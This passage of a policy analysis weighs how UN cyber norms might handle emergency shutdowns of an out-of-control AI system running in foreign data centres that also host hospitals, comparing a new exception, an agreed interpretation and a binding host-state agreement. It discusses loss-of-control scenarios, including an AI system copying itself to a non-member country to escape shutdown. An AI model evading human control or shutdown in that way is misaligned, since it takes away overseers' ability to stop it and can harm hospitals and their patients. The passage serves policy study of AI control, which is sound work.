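The most serious objection, also inferred, is that governments would use the exception as a pretext. A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI industry could claim that one of the rival's systems was out of control, and keep its evidence secret. Kommersant reported that China's delegate told the July plenary that one state, clearly meaning the United States, openly planned to use cyber operations to destroy other countries' critical infrastructure. Given this distrust, if either country attacked a data centre in the other and called it an emergency measure, the other would be unlikely to believe the claim.

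An exception could also weaken the protection of hospitals. The 2021 agreement on health care lists no emergencies in which hospitals lose their protection. If states added an exception for AI, other governments could ask for exceptions for terrorism, ransomware or wartime propaganda. Pakistan, by contrast, has proposed putting health care strictly off limits.

States also have not agreed on what counts as an AI emergency. In September, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He was not discussing the cyber norms, but his request suggests that no common definition exists.

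His panel has proposed defining "loss of control" as a situation where humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. This definition would be a useful starting point, but it doesn't take into account how dangerous the loss of control is, so an uncontrolled agent that sends junk email could meet it. An exception would also need a test for expected harm, which is the kind of prediction experts disagree about most.

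The panel's definition also makes it harder to bypass the host state. If the host can reliably stop the system by telling an operator to switch off one tenant, humans can still stop it, and the definition is not met. The acting state would usually have to ask the host before it could know whether the exception applied. This is good for hospitals, but it removes much of the speed an exception was supposed to provide.

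Small states have raised a more practical objection, which applies to any new norm. Kiribati said in July that it lacked the delegates and experts for "an open-ended renegotiation", and Costa Rica warned against reopening existing agreements. The Mechanism works by consensus, so one state could block an exception, and states might spend years arguing about it and delay work on contacts and procedures.

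These objections are stronger than the case for an exception. The risk that states would use an exception as a pretext might be worth accepting if the exception could make a necessary shutdown lawful, but it can't. Only the proposal's safeguards are useful, and states can agree on those without an exception.

### An agreed interpretation without new text

States could leave the eleven norms as they are and explain how they apply to an AI emergency, as they did for health care in 2021.

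An interpretation could resolve several disputes that would otherwise arise during the emergency:

- The host state should treat an attack by an AI system that nobody directs as "malicious" activity when another government asks for help under the assistance norm.
- A state that knows its operation will take a hospital offline can't avoid Norm 13(f) by saying the hospital was not its target.
- The review that the 2021 experts recommended applies to emergency shutdowns, including those a government orders on its own territory.

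These points are inferences about what would be useful, and states have not proposed them. But states could discuss them using ideas from the July plenary. Switzerland suggested that UNIDIR prepare realistic scenarios for the thematic groups, and Nigeria supported scenario-based discussions. An AI system sharing servers with hospitals would make a good scenario, because diplomats would have to consider several norms at once. Colombia invited states to publish their own interpretations of particular norms, which a government can do without waiting for consensus.

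Some participants would object to discussing AI in the Global Mechanism at all. In its *Oral statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), Access Now asked states not to duplicate other UN work on AI and to focus on issues where the Mechanism has something unique to add. A discussion of how the critical infrastructure norms apply to a shutdown seems to meet that condition, since no other UN body is responsible for those norms.

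An interpretation would still be voluntary and could not authorise a break-in. Its main benefit would be to make it harder to justify a refusal by the host state or excuse careless side effects.

### An agreement among states that host large AI data centres

A smaller group of states, those with the largest AI data centres, could go further by making binding promises to each other. Each could promise to keep an official on call who can order a shutdown, to check urgent warnings within a fixed time, and to require operators to be able to isolate a single tenant. They could also keep hospitals' computer systems out of the data centres where companies run their most powerful AI systems, or at least ensure that those hospitals have backups elsewhere.

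Unlike an exception or an interpretation, such an agreement could let a host state consent in advance to a particular kind of foreign help, for example if its own officials failed to respond within an agreed time. An operation within the limits of that consent would not violate the host's sovereignty. Few governments would want to give a rival such permission, so it is more realistic to begin with governments promising to shut the system down themselves.

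This agreement is also an inference, but others have proposed related ones. According to Xinhua, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Security Council that states should start with narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and should develop ways to verify each other's AI capabilities. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, and in September it joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced AI, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*.

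The United States is the most important obstacle, because it hosts more large AI data centres than any other country. President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He might accept a narrow arrangement between governments, particularly if it left each country in charge of its own data centres. He has already accepted one with China, on a channel for AI incidents. An agreement without the United States could protect hospitals that use data centres in the states that joined, but it would not cover many of the data centres where a dangerous system is most likely to be running.

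The agreement would also bind only its members. A system could copy itself to a country outside the group, and a hospital in a non-member state could lose its records in a shutdown that every member had approved. The members could reduce the second problem by promising to warn the hospital's government and pay for the harm.
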